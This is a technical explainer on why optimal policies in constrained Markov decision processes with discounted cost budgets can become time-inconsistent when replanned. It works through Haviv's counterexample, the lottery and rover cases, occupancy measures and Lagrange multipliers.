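# Time inconsistency of policies optimized under discounted cost budgets

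## What is a discounted cost budget, and when is a plan time-consistent?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, earns rewards and must keep some cost within a limit. The cost may stand for energy, time, wear on a machine or exposure to danger. Operations researchers and roboticists use the model, and it is the standard framework for reinforcement learning (software that learns to act by trial and error) when safety matters as well as performance. The most common version uses a discounted cost budget, which is a limit on the expected total cost in which later costs count for less than earlier ones.

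With a discounted cost budget, unlike in problems without a budget, the plan that is best at the start can stop being best partway through, even if nothing unexpected happens and the agent's preferences stay the same. This happens because the agent solves the same problem again from its current state. The original plan is then called time-inconsistent. An agent that follows its first plan stays within the budget, but one that replans along the way can exceed it even though each plan, taken alone, respects it.

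### The decision process and the budget

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. The process also has a starting distribution, which gives the chance of beginning in each state and may assign probability 1 to a single state.

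A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history so far, and it may randomize. A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state, using the same rule at every time, and it may also randomize.

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35. One can also read γ as the probability that the process continues for another step. The discounted total is then the expected plain total up to a random end. Write π for a policy, and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps. The expected discounted reward is

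R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E averages over the starting state, the transitions and any randomness in the policy. A CMDP adds a cost for each action in each state. The expected discounted cost C(π) has the same form, with costs c₀, c₁, c₂ in place of rewards. The problem is then:

maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the budget. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) state the problem in this form for training neural networks to control simulated robots, and allow several costs, each with its own limit. A single cost is enough to produce everything discussed here. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) still give the same definition, but object that it bounds cost only on average.

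An agent with d = 1 meets its budget exactly if it runs up a discounted cost of 10 in one run out of ten and nothing in the other nine. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a controller that has to keep a temperature below a maximum. The constraint limits the expected cost over many episodes but does not forbid any single violation. For an AI agent that serves many separate requests, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that an expected-cost limit does not directly express compliance on each request. The agent takes the average in C(π) at the start, over everything that might happen from then on.

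### A three-state example

The smallest useful example has no randomness. The process begins in state s0, moves to s1, then to s2, and ends. In each state the agent either spends or saves. Saving earns nothing and costs nothing. Spending costs 1 and earns 3 in s0, 2 in s1 and 1 in s2. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 1.

| State | Reward for spending | Cost of spending | Reward, discounted to s0 | Cost, discounted to s0 |
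| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| s1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| s2 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Discounting shrinks reward and cost by the same factor, so it does not change how much reward each unit of budget yields in a given state. That yield is 3 in s0, 2 in s1 and 1 in s2. The best plan is therefore to spend in s0 and save in s1 and s2, which earns a reward of 3 and uses the whole budget of 1. Randomizing does not help, because moving any of the budget to a later state would yield less reward.

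The plan is a stationary policy. It attaches one action to each state and needs no clock and no memory.

### Bellman's principle

When there is no budget, the rest of an optimal policy after any opening decisions is itself an optimal policy for the state those decisions led to. Bellman (1954) called this the principle of optimality in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a policy is optimal from the start, but with probability p > 0 it enters some state y at time t and earns δ less from there than the best available continuation. Replacing only that continuation with the best one doesn't change rewards before time t or on branches that miss y, so the total rises by γ^t · p · δ. The original policy was therefore not optimal.

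The same reasoning gives Bellman's equation for the best value V(s) obtainable from a state s:

V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ] },

where s′ is the random next state. The starting distribution appears nowhere in it. A policy that takes a maximizing action in every state is thus optimal from every state at once, and for every starting distribution. Where the agent begins changes how much it can earn and has no effect on what it should do.

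Without a budget, we can solve the three-state example by working backward. State s2 is worth 1, s1 is worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, and s0 is worth 3 + 0.9 × 2.9 = 5.61. The agent spends in every state, at a discounted cost of 2.71.

The swap works only if p is greater than zero. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample in which a policy takes a foolish action in a state it enters with probability zero. The policy is still optimal from the start, because the mistake does not affect the average. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, therefore state the principle in terms of reachable states, meaning those the process enters with positive probability under the policy.

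With a budget, the swap can fail, because the better continuation at y may also have a higher cost, and that cost counts toward the same budget as the costs of every earlier step and every other branch. In the three-state example, switching from saving to spending in s1 would add 1.8 to the total reward, but it would also raise the total cost from 1 to 1.9, which exceeds the budget set at s0.

Suppose the agent arrives in s1 and maximizes reward from there, subject to a fresh budget of 1 on expected discounted cost. Spending in s1 earns 2 and costs 1, which the budget allows, while saving there and spending in s2 earns 0.9. The agent therefore chooses to spend, although one step earlier it planned to save.

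### Time consistency

Time consistency concerns a problem that an agent solves repeatedly. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, describe a decision maker who solves a problem at the first date, obtains rules for all later dates, and then writes down a new problem at each later date. This family of problems is time-consistent if the rules from the first date remain optimal in every later problem.

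The definition doesn't specify what the later problems are. Without a budget, the obvious choice is to drop the steps that have passed and keep the rest, but a budget also requires choosing what limit applies at the later date. Carpentier and colleagues (2010) keep the limit unchanged, which they call a naive modelling choice because the agent's view of the constraint may evolve over time. Under this choice, the agent replans with the full budget, solving again from its current state with the original d and ignoring costs it has already incurred or allotted to other outcomes. This makes the three-state problem time-inconsistent, and an agent that replans this way at every step ends up spending in all three states.

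So one cannot ask whether a CMDP is time-consistent without saying which budget the agent gets later. I

n a stricter version of the definition, Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, require the remaining rules to be optimal from every possible later state, including those the plan would never visit. The three-state plan fails on either version, since s1 lies on its path.

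Time inconsistency is easy to confuse with a policy varying over time or depending on where it started.

A policy can vary with time and still be time-consistent. For example, a dam operator might sell electricity over twelve periods at prices known in advance, with no constraint on the final water level. At the same water level, the operator should release more when the price is high than when it is low and about to rise, so the best rule differs from period to period. But an operator who solves the problem again in period six gets the same rule for periods six to twelve. Carpentier and colleagues prove this in general for unconstrained problems of this type.

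Constraints do, however, make the optimal policy depend on where the agent starts. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a CMDP generally has no policy that is optimal for all starting distributions, so the problem must be solved again when the distribution changes. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example. An agent in the left state can stay or cross to the right, and an agent in the right state can only stay. Only the first step counts (γ = 0). Crossing earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a safety measure, while starting in the right state scores +1, and the expected score must be at least zero. If the agent is certain to start on the left, it is not allowed to cross. If it starts there with probability 3/4, the 1/4 chance of starting on the right contributes 1/4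 to the expected score, which offsets crossing with probability 1/3. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it can always cross.

Dependence on the start causes trouble only when the agent replans, because replanning in a state treats that state as a new start. If the agent in the two-state illustration plans at odds of 3/4, learns that it is on the left, and solves again, its original plan is now forbidden. In the three-state example, the original plan is still allowed at s1 but is no longer the best. A plan can become inconsistent in either way.

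The classic economic treatment of plans that their makers later abandon is Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which considers a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time and is free to reconsider. Strotz shows that the person will generally depart from the original plan, even if everything they expected comes true, unless they discount future utility at a constant rate. With a constant rate, the weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person keeps to the plan.

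The three-state example discounts at a constant rate, so Strotz's mechanism cannot explain its time inconsistency. The inconsistency comes from the budget: the agent in s1 has a full budget of 1 again, while Strotz's consumer reconsiders with only what remains of the original stock. If that stock were replenished at every date, the consumer would abandon the original plan too, whatever the discounting.

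The best policy can be time-inconsistent even if it doesn't change over time, as the stationary three-state plan shows. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, for a broad class of constrained discounted problems, a stationary optimal policy (possibly a randomized one) exists whenever at least one policy satisfies the constraints.

### The price of cost

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on cost. For a number λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, define the Lagrangian

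L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d).

With λ fixed, the term λd is constant, so maximizing L is an ordinary unconstrained problem in which each step's reward is reduced by λ times its cost. We choose λ to minimize the maximum of L. In the three-state example, any λ between 2 and 3 does this. At λ = 2.5, spending is worth 0.5 in s0, −0.5 in s1 and −1.5 in s2, so the agent spends only in s0.

The price alone does not always determine the policy. If the budget is raised to 1.45, the best plan spends in s0 and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to spend in s1. The matching price is 2, and at that price spending in s1 has a net value of zero, so always spending there, never spending and tossing the coin all give the same value of L. But always spending exceeds the budget, and never spending gives up reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that such ties arise whenever the constrained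 optimum has to randomize.

Because the priced problem has no constraint, Bellman's principle applies to it. At a price of λ = 2.5, the agent in s1 still prefers to save. Solving again in s1 with the full budget of 1 gives a different price, between 1 and 2, and spending in s1 is worthwhile at any price below 2.

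## Which examples show an optimal plan ceasing to be optimal later?

In the three-state example, the agent has spent its whole budget by the time it reaches s1, so a second full budget unsurprisingly changes its choice. In the best-known counterexample, the agent has spent nothing when it replans, and the only change is that one of two possible outcomes is no longer possible.

### Haviv's example

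Haviv published the example in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and Chong and colleagues reproduce it with its numbers. The process starts in state x, where the agent has no choice. With probability 0.5 it enters chain 1, a group of states that it never leaves and that gives no reward, and with probability 0.5 it reaches state y. At y the agent picks between two actions. Action a leads to chain 2, which gives a reward of 10 per step, and action b leads to chain 3, which gives 20.

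Some states in each chain are bad. The process spends a fraction 0.2 of its time in bad states if it is in chain 1, and 0.1 if it is in chain 3. The constraint is that the expected long-run fraction of time in bad states must be at most 0.125.

From x, action b gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit, so the plan takes a. Chong and colleagues note that no other policy satisfies the limit. This also holds for randomized policies if the fraction in chain 2 is 0.05, because a then gives exactly 0.125 and any chance of taking b would push the total over the limit.

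If the same problem starts from y instead, action b gives a fraction of 0.1, which is within the limit of 0.125, and earns twice as much as a. The best policy from y therefore takes b, although the best policy from x takes a at y.

Haviv stresses that the optimal policy from x is unique, so the inconsistency can't come from an unlucky choice among equally good plans. The process also reaches y half the time, so the example doesn't rely on a state of probability zero, where Bellman's principle can fail even without a budget.

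A long-run average ignores any finite number of steps, so the trip from x to y uses up none of the limit. What rules out b at x is the time the process would spend in bad states in chain 1. By the time the agent chooses, it knows that the process did not go there. (Chong and colleagues calculate that a limit of 0.05 at y, in place of 0.125, would keep the plan optimal.)

The example depends on the process being multichain, meaning it can settle into one of several groups of states and cannot move between them. If every state instead had a small chance of sending the process back to x, the long-run average would be the same from every starting state, and an agent that solved the problem again at y would find its old plan still optimal.

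### A discounted version

Haviv's example needs almost no changes for a discounted budget, although costs are counted differently. The states, the coin toss at x and the two actions stay the same, and the discount factor is 0.9. The process is in x at time 0, where it incurs no cost and earns no reward. At time 1 it is in either chain 1 or y.

The example can be restated by replacing each fraction of time with a total discounted cost, counted from time 1: 0.2 for chain 1, 0.05 for action a and 0.1 for action b. A constant cost of 0.02 per step from time 1 onward adds up to 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and constant costs of 0.005 and 0.01 per step give the other two totals. Likewise, rewards of 1 per step after a and 2 per step after b add up to 10 and 20.

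The budget at x is 0.1125. This is 0.9 times Haviv's 0.125, because every cost now falls at least one step after the start.

| Choice at y | Cost seen from x | Within 0.1125? | Cost seen from y | Within 0.1125? | Reward seen from y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.1125 | yes, exactly | 0.05 | yes | 10 |
| b | 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.135 | no | 0.1 | yes | 20 |

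Randomizing at y does not help. If the agent takes b with probability q, the cost seen from x is 0.1125 + 0.0225q, which is over budget for every q above zero. The process visits y only once, so q is the only thing the agent can vary, and always taking a is the only policy within the budget. Its reward seen from x is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5.

When the agent reaches y and solves again with a budget of 0.1125, b fits within the budget, so the agent switches to it. Each plan was within the budget when the agent made it. But the resulting behavior, taking b whenever the process reaches y, has a cost of 0.135 measured from x.

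The cost of 0.05 for action a keeps the arithmetic simple. If a were free, the agent at x could plan to toss a fair coin at y and stay within its budget, since 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1) is again 0.1125. It would still abandon that plan on reaching y and take b for certain.

Unlike the original, the discounted version doesn't need separate chains. If every state had a sufficiently small chance of returning to x, the totals would shift only slightly. With the budget set to the new cost of always taking a, the agent would still plan a at x and prefer b at y. Under discounting, early steps keep their weight in the total no matter how many steps follow, so the starting state always matters.

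### Plans that are too lax for a later budget

In Haviv's example the plan is stricter than the fresh solution, but a plan can also be laxer. Chong and colleagues show this with a lottery example they call "squander or save". *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives a two-step version with a full set of numbers. A person wins a lottery with probability 0.1, learns the result, and then either squanders or saves. The overall probability of bankruptcy must not exceed 0.3.

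| Lottery result | Choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| win | squander | 50 | 1 |
| win | save | 30 | 0.05 |
| lose | squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| lose | save | 10 | 0.2 |

Chow and Pavone consider only policies that do not randomize. The best of these is to squander after a win and save after a loss. It has an expected satisfaction of 14 and leads to bankruptcy with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Bankruptcy is certain after a win, but wins are rare enough to keep the overall probability below the limit of 0.3. A winner who solves the problem again with the same limit has to save.

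(Chow and Pavone describe this plan correctly at first, but later in the same example they compute the best value as 12, from saving in both cases. That can't be the optimum, since the plan worth 14 satisfies the limit.)

Squandering after a win is optimal only if randomizing is banned. It adds about 21 units of satisfaction per unit of bankruptcy risk (20 for an extra 0.95), while squandering after a loss adds 50 (10 for an extra 0.2). A person who may randomize should therefore save after a win and squander after a loss with probability 0.64, which raises expected satisfaction to 17.75. This plan is still inconsistent, but now after a loss, where its bankruptcy risk of about 0.33 exceeds a fresh limit of 0.3.

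*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives a more practical example, in which a rover chooses between two tunnels in a cave. The process is partially observable, so the rover can't see the state directly and acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Tunnel A offers more reward, but it has a 0.5 chance of being rocky, and rocks do damage that costs 10. The expected cost must stay within 5. The rover's sensor reads the terrain correctly with probability 0.8.

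If the sensor indicates rocks, the probability that tunnel A is rocky rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of entering it to 8. If the sensor indicates clear ground, the expected cost falls to 2. Each reading comes up half the time, so a plan to take tunnel A whatever the sensor shows has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which meets the budget. In the simplified version without discounting that Ho and colleagues analyze, this plan earns 12, while committing to tunnel B at the outset earns 10. The optimal plan is therefore to enter tunnel A even when the sensor indicates rocks, although tunnel B is still open and would meet the budget. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

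They introduce the example by attributing the behavior to the low probability of a bad reading, but their own numbers put that probability at one half. The plan stays within budget because the low cost after a good reading offsets the high cost after a bad one.

Ho and colleagues show that a rover that starts toward tunnel A and switches to tunnel B after a bad reading earns less in expectation than one that commits to B from the start, even though switching looks sensible after the reading. They conclude that replanning during execution is often ineffective in such problems.

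Replanning with the full budget can therefore break the original budget, as in Haviv's example, or give up reward, as in the rover example. It can even make a loss certain. Osogami and Morimura (2012), in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, describe a traveler who wants a short expected journey from A to C, subject to a limit of 130 minutes on a risk measure that gives extra weight to long delays. The best plan is to go to an intersection B′, check the traffic, and then detour through B if traffic is normal or drive straight to C if it is busy. But when the traveler finds busy traffic at B′ and solves again, the direct road exceeds the risk limit, leaving only the detour. A traveler who replans therefore always drives from A to B′ to B to C, which takes five minutes longer than going from A to B to C without passing through B′, whether traffic is normal or busy. The constraint is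 not on an expected cost, so the example doesn't prove that a discounted cost budget can lead to a certain loss, but the traveler changes course for the same reason as the rover.

### An uncertain starting state

The two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* moves the chance event to the very beginning. As before, crossing earns 1 and scores −1 on safety, and starting on the right gives +1 on both. Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability that the agent stays there. Then:

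expected reward = β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

expected safety score = −β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

The reward falls as p rises, so the agent wants the smallest p that keeps the safety score at or above zero. For β above one half, that is

p = (2β − 1) / β.

At β = 0.9, for example, the agent stays with probability 8/9, and when β is at most 0.5 it always crosses. Because the best probability of staying changes with β, no stationary policy is optimal for all starting distributions.

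Even so, one policy is optimal from each starting state taken alone. An agent that knows it is on the left must stay, and one on the right can only stay, so "always stay" is optimal from both. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* draws this distinction in its notes, but mistakenly names the policy that crosses, which the constraint forbids from the left. In this example, an agent that always knew its state when it planned would never contradict its earlier plan by replanning.

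With γ = 0 there is no future to discount, which makes the example look artificial. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, work it out for positive discount factors too. An agent that crosses scores −1 at once and then +1 at every later step, which totals −1 + γ/(1 − γ). An agent that stays gets another chance to cross at the next step. The expected safety score from the left is therefore

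(1 − p) / (1 − γp) × (2γ − 1) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 1/4 and a 7/9 chance of starting on the left, the best stationary policy stays with probability 1/2. An agent still on the left after one step would cross with probability 1/2 under this policy, but it would have to stay if it solved the problem again from there.

The formula also shows that the example works only when γ is below 1/2. At or above that value, the later gains on the right make up for the penalty of crossing, so the score from the left is never negative and the agent can always cross. With a discount factor like 0.9, which is closer to what practitioners use, this particular conflict disappears unless the required score is above zero.

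### What the examples share

An expected budget is a single limit on a sum over everything that could happen. Suppose the agent follows a policy π and look ahead to time t. Write P(y) for the probability of being in state y at that time, and C_y(π) for the expected discounted cost from y onward, measured at y. The budget then requires

(expected discounted cost before t) + γ^t · Σ P(y) · C_y(π) ≤ d,

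where the sum runs over all states y. When the agent replans in one particular y with the full budget, it replaces this condition with C_y(π) ≤ d. The costs before t vanish, the costs in every other state vanish, and so does the factor γ^t. Any one of these changes can overturn the plan.

In Haviv's example and its discounted version, the optimal plan changes because of costs in other states. Part of the budget at x goes to chain 1, but the agent at y ignores chain 1's cost because chain 1 can no longer happen. The lottery, the rover and the two-state example have the same structure, except that the other outcomes have low costs, which leaves room in the budget for a high-cost one. All of these examples depend on chance. If x always led to y in the discounted version, action b would cost 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 seen from x and 0.1 seen from y. Both are within the budget of 0.1125, so the agent would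 plan b and stick to it.

In the three-state example, the optimal plan changes without any randomness because the agent forgets the cost it has already incurred. The discount factor γ^t can also cause this by itself, without randomness or earlier costs. Again let x always lead to y, but raise the cost of b to 0.12. Discounted to x, this cost is 0.108, which is within the limit of 0.1125, so the agent plans to take b. One step later, the cost is 0.12, which exceeds the same limit, so the agent can no longer take b with probability 1.

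Whether the agent at y should ignore chain 1 is disputed. Haviv's intuition was that b is the right choice there. Chong and colleagues relate this intuition to a requirement from the risk-averse planning literature that a decision should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows to be impossible. They also argue that a constraint should cover only what the agent's decisions can affect. The agent had no control over whether the process entered chain 1.

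This argument is persuasive if the budget is meant to protect whoever is affected at y, but much weaker if the budget represents a real total. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of the discounted process and can tolerate a combined discounted cost of 112.5. Taking a keeps the expected total at 112.5. Taking b raises it to 135, which exceeds the operator's limit even though every copy that reached y had already escaped chain 1.

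### Earlier reports of the problem

Later authors usually trace the problem to Haviv, who proposed solving it with limits that must hold on every path. Chow and Pavone also credit Ross and Varadarajan (1989) and Sennott (1995) with pointing out that constrained problems can be time-inconsistent. There is little evidence of an earlier counterexample. Chong and colleagues cite Ross and Varadarajan, and an earlier paper by Sennott, only as studies of constrained decision processes, and they say the literature had not addressed the issue Haviv raised.

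Related papers by the same researchers address other questions. Sennott (1993), in *Constrained Average Cost Markov Decision Chains*, proves that an optimal policy exists under a limit on expected average cost, and that it needs to randomize between two stationary policies that differ in at most one state. Ross and Varadarajan's *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* treats the kind of process that Haviv used, but with a limit on average cost that must hold with probability one. It mainly shows that a nearly optimal stationary policy exists whenever some policy meets the limit. Neither abstract mentions a plan that stops being optimal, so Haviv's remains the earliest clearly documented example with an expected-cost limit.

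Haviv studied time inconsistency with long-run averages, as did Chong and colleagues. Chow and Pavone studied it with costs summed over a fixed number of steps. In 2023, Ho and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet explored it for expected cumulative costs when the agent can't observe the state.

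## Does the optimal policy have to change over time?

The optimal policy doesn't have to change over time if reward and cost share one discount factor and the starting distribution is fixed. Some stationary policy, which may need to be randomized, is then at least as good as any policy that depends on the time or on past costs. When reward and cost have different discount factors, the best policy usually does change over time, and using a stationary one instead can lose most of the reward.

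### Why a stationary policy is enough

The proof works by counting how often a policy takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy gives every pair of a state s and an action a the weight

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(state s and action a at time t),

where the sum runs over all times t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The expected discounted reward depends on the policy only through these weights:

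R(π) = Σ ν(s, a) · r(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where the sum now runs over all pairs. The same formula with c in place of r gives the expected discounted cost. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same reward and the same cost, however different they look step by step.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that for any policy, including one that uses the whole history, there is a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. Write ν(s) for the total weight of state s over all its actions. The stationary policy picks action a in state s with probability

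π′(a | s) = ν(s, a) / ν(s),

and does anything at all in states with zero weight. To see that this works, write μ(s′) for the probability of starting in s′. Under any policy, the process is in s′ either because it started there or because it moved there from somewhere else, so

ν(s′) = (1 − γ) · μ(s′) + γ · Σ ν(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a).

Replacing ν(s, a) by ν(s) · π′(a | s) turns this into a system of linear equations with one unknown, ν(s), for each state. The state weights of π′ solve the same system. The system has only one solution, because the total absolute difference between any two solutions is at most γ times itself and so must be zero. So π′ gives every state the same weight as the original policy does, and by construction it splits that weight among the actions in the same way.

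In a simple example with one state, the agent can either act, which earns 1 and costs 1, or wait, which earns and costs nothing. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 1. If the agent acts only at the first step, acting gets 0.1 of the total discounted weight, so the matching stationary policy acts with probability 0.1 at every step. Both policies have an expected discounted cost and reward of 1. No policy within the budget can do better, because reward always equals cost.

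The two policies match only in their expected totals from the start. The agent that acts once incurs a cost of exactly 1 in every run, while the randomizing agent incurs 1 on average. One step later, the first agent will incur no further cost, but the second still expects a cost of 1. If both then solve the problem again with a full budget of 1, the randomizing agent's old policy is still optimal, so it is time-consistent. The other agent's policy is not, because never acting again is no longer optimal.

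### How much randomizing the agent needs

Occupancy measures also turn the problem into a linear program, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are the weights ν(s, a). They must be nonnegative, satisfy the equation above for every state, and keep the total cost Σ ν(s, a) · c(s, a) at or below (1 − γ) · d. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) gives the equivalent program for minimizing one cost under limits on others, and recovers the policy by dividing ν(s, a) by ν(s) as before. According to the same paper, researchers typically use linear programming because the constraints rule out the usual dynamic programming algorithms.

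The agent needs to randomize very little because of the structure of the linear program. If a linear program of this kind has a solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than constraints. Here there is one constraint per state and one for the budget. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one action with positive weight, so with a single budget the agent needs to mix two actions in at most one state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves more generally that with M budget constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomizes.

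Even one such state can mean randomizing forever, since the process may keep returning to it. The same paper proves that another optimal policy stops randomizing after some step but varies with time before then. In the one-state example, acting once and then never again is such a policy. Time dependence is therefore optional with one discount factor, and some designers might prefer it to randomizing forever.

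Banning randomization altogether is harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions websites and self-driving cars, where engineers may struggle to justify random decisions. But the best policy without randomization can earn much less reward than the best randomized one, and deciding whether any stationary policy without randomization meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

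The existence result also depends on discounting. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a constrained problem with long-run averages may have no optimal stationary policy, even if the agent can travel between all the states that matter, so they have to assume that one exists.

### One price for every reachable state

If the optimal policy can stay the same over time, so can the Lagrange multiplier at which it maximizes the Lagrangian. Let λ be the multiplier that minimizes the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies. At λ, this maximum equals R*, the best reward in the constrained problem. An optimal constrained policy has a Lagrangian value of R* plus λ times its unused budget, which is at least R*, so it is one of the policies that maximize the Lagrangian at λ.

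By Bellman's principle, the policy then maximizes reward minus λ times cost from every state it can reach, at the same λ.

In the discounted version of Haviv's example, action a at y is worth 10 − 0.05λ and action b is worth 20 − 0.1λ, so a is at least as good as b whenever λ is 200 or more. Every such λ supports the plan made at x. At λ = 250, a is worth −2.5 and b is worth −5, both when the agent plans at x and when it arrives at y. If the agent instead solves the problem again at y with the full budget of 0.1125, even b leaves some budget unused, so λ drops to zero and the agent switches to b.

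Chong and colleagues prove a corresponding result for long-run averages. Their first theorem lists conditions that together make a policy optimal from a given start:

- The policy meets the limit.
- The price is not negative.
- The price is zero unless the policy uses the limit in full.
- At every state the process passes through, the policy's action maximizes the right-hand side of Bellman's equation for the priced reward.

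The second theorem extends the last condition to every reachable state, with the same Lagrange multiplier and value function. The condition holds with probability one along the path, and the process enters each reachable state with positive probability, so the condition must hold there too.

This doesn't make the policy optimal from a reachable state under the original limit, because the conditions on the limit may fail. Chong and colleagues name feasibility as the main hurdle and cite Haviv's example, but the plan in that example is still feasible at y, where a leads to bad states at most 0.05 of the time and the limit is 0.125. The third condition fails there, because the Lagrange multiplier is positive but most of the limit goes unused.

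Their theorems also don't quite cover Haviv's example. Their Bellman equation contains a single long-run average, which has to be the same in every chain the process may enter. But whatever the price, the priced average is at most 0 in chain 1 and at least 10 in chain 2. Direct calculation still confirms their conclusion that a limit of 0.05 at y keeps the plan optimal. The discounted version doesn't have this problem, because its Bellman equation has no long-run average term.

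An agent that replans with the Lagrange multiplier on cost held fixed therefore follows its first plan, except possibly where two or more actions tie for best.

### What happens at a tie

The two-state example shows how much a tie can matter. With γ = 0 and a 3/4 chance of starting on the left, the best policy crosses with probability 1/3. The constraint requires the safety score to be at least zero, so the Lagrangian adds λ times the score to the reward. Crossing is then worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0.

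| Price | Best action on the left | Expected reward | Expected safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 1 | cross | 1 | −1/2 |
| exactly 1 | cross, stay or any mixture | from 1/4 to 1 | from 1/4 to −1/2 |
| above 1 | stay | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The optimal policy earns 1/2 with a safety score of zero. It appears only in the middle row, where λ is 1 and all policies are equally good. The probability 1/3 therefore can't be determined from λ alone. An agent that replans with this λ may always cross, which violates the constraint, or always stay, which gives up half the reward.

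Fixing the multiplier turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one without a budget, which always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. If only randomized policies solve the constrained problem, this policy ties with them at the optimal multiplier, so the multiplier alone can't single out a solution. Ding and colleagues call the mistake of solving the ordinary problem instead, even with the optimal multiplier, the "scalarization fallacy".

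*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but if the opponent can adapt, the only safe strategy is to play all three equally often. In a CMDP, the agent likewise needs a policy that is optimal at λ and whose payoff can't be lowered by changing λ. Such a policy meets the budget, and uses it in full if λ is positive.

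For an agent that already has a complete plan, the remedy is to store the plan's probabilities along with λ and use them wherever two actions tie. This is harder for an agent that has to learn the policy and λ together. The blog post simulates a problem with one state and two actions in which the best policy takes each action half the time. If λ changes slowly and the policy quickly, the policy keeps swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other. The policy settles only when it changes more slowly than λ. According to the post, in nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs that use two speeds, λ is the slower of the two.

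Ding and colleagues avoid the swings by adding two small terms to the objective, a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic term in the Lagrange multiplier. The new objective has exactly one solution, and they prove that their method converges to a near-optimal policy. A second method keeps the original objective and uses a modified gradient step.

### Adjusting the price during execution

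Another approach is to keep updating the Lagrange multipliers while the agent acts. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, motivate it with a monitoring problem. An agent moves among three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and a third in R2, and it is rewarded for time in R0. With the optimal multipliers, every policy scores the same. Choosing between the two available moves by a fair coin toss at every step solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place.

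The problem has two multipliers, λ1 for time in R1 and λ2 for time in R2. If both are below 1, the agent spends half its time in R0. If λ1 is above 1 and larger than λ2, the agent stays in R1 forever. If λ2 is above 1 and larger than λ1, it stays in R2 forever. When both equal 1, the agent receives the same reward everywhere, so all policies are equally good.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat the prices as part of the state. In training, the agent learns a good policy for every combination of prices. In execution, it starts with all prices at zero and updates them after each short stretch of steps:

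new λi = max{ 0, λi − η · (average of ri over the stretch − ci) }.

Here ri is the reward for requirement i (r1 is 1 whenever the agent is in R1), ci is the required average, and η is the step size. Each λi rises while the agent falls short of requirement i and drops while the agent exceeds it, so it tracks the accumulated shortfall. In the monitoring problem, λ1 rises above 1 when the agent has been away from R1 for a long time. The agent then goes to R1 and stays there, and λ1 drops again.

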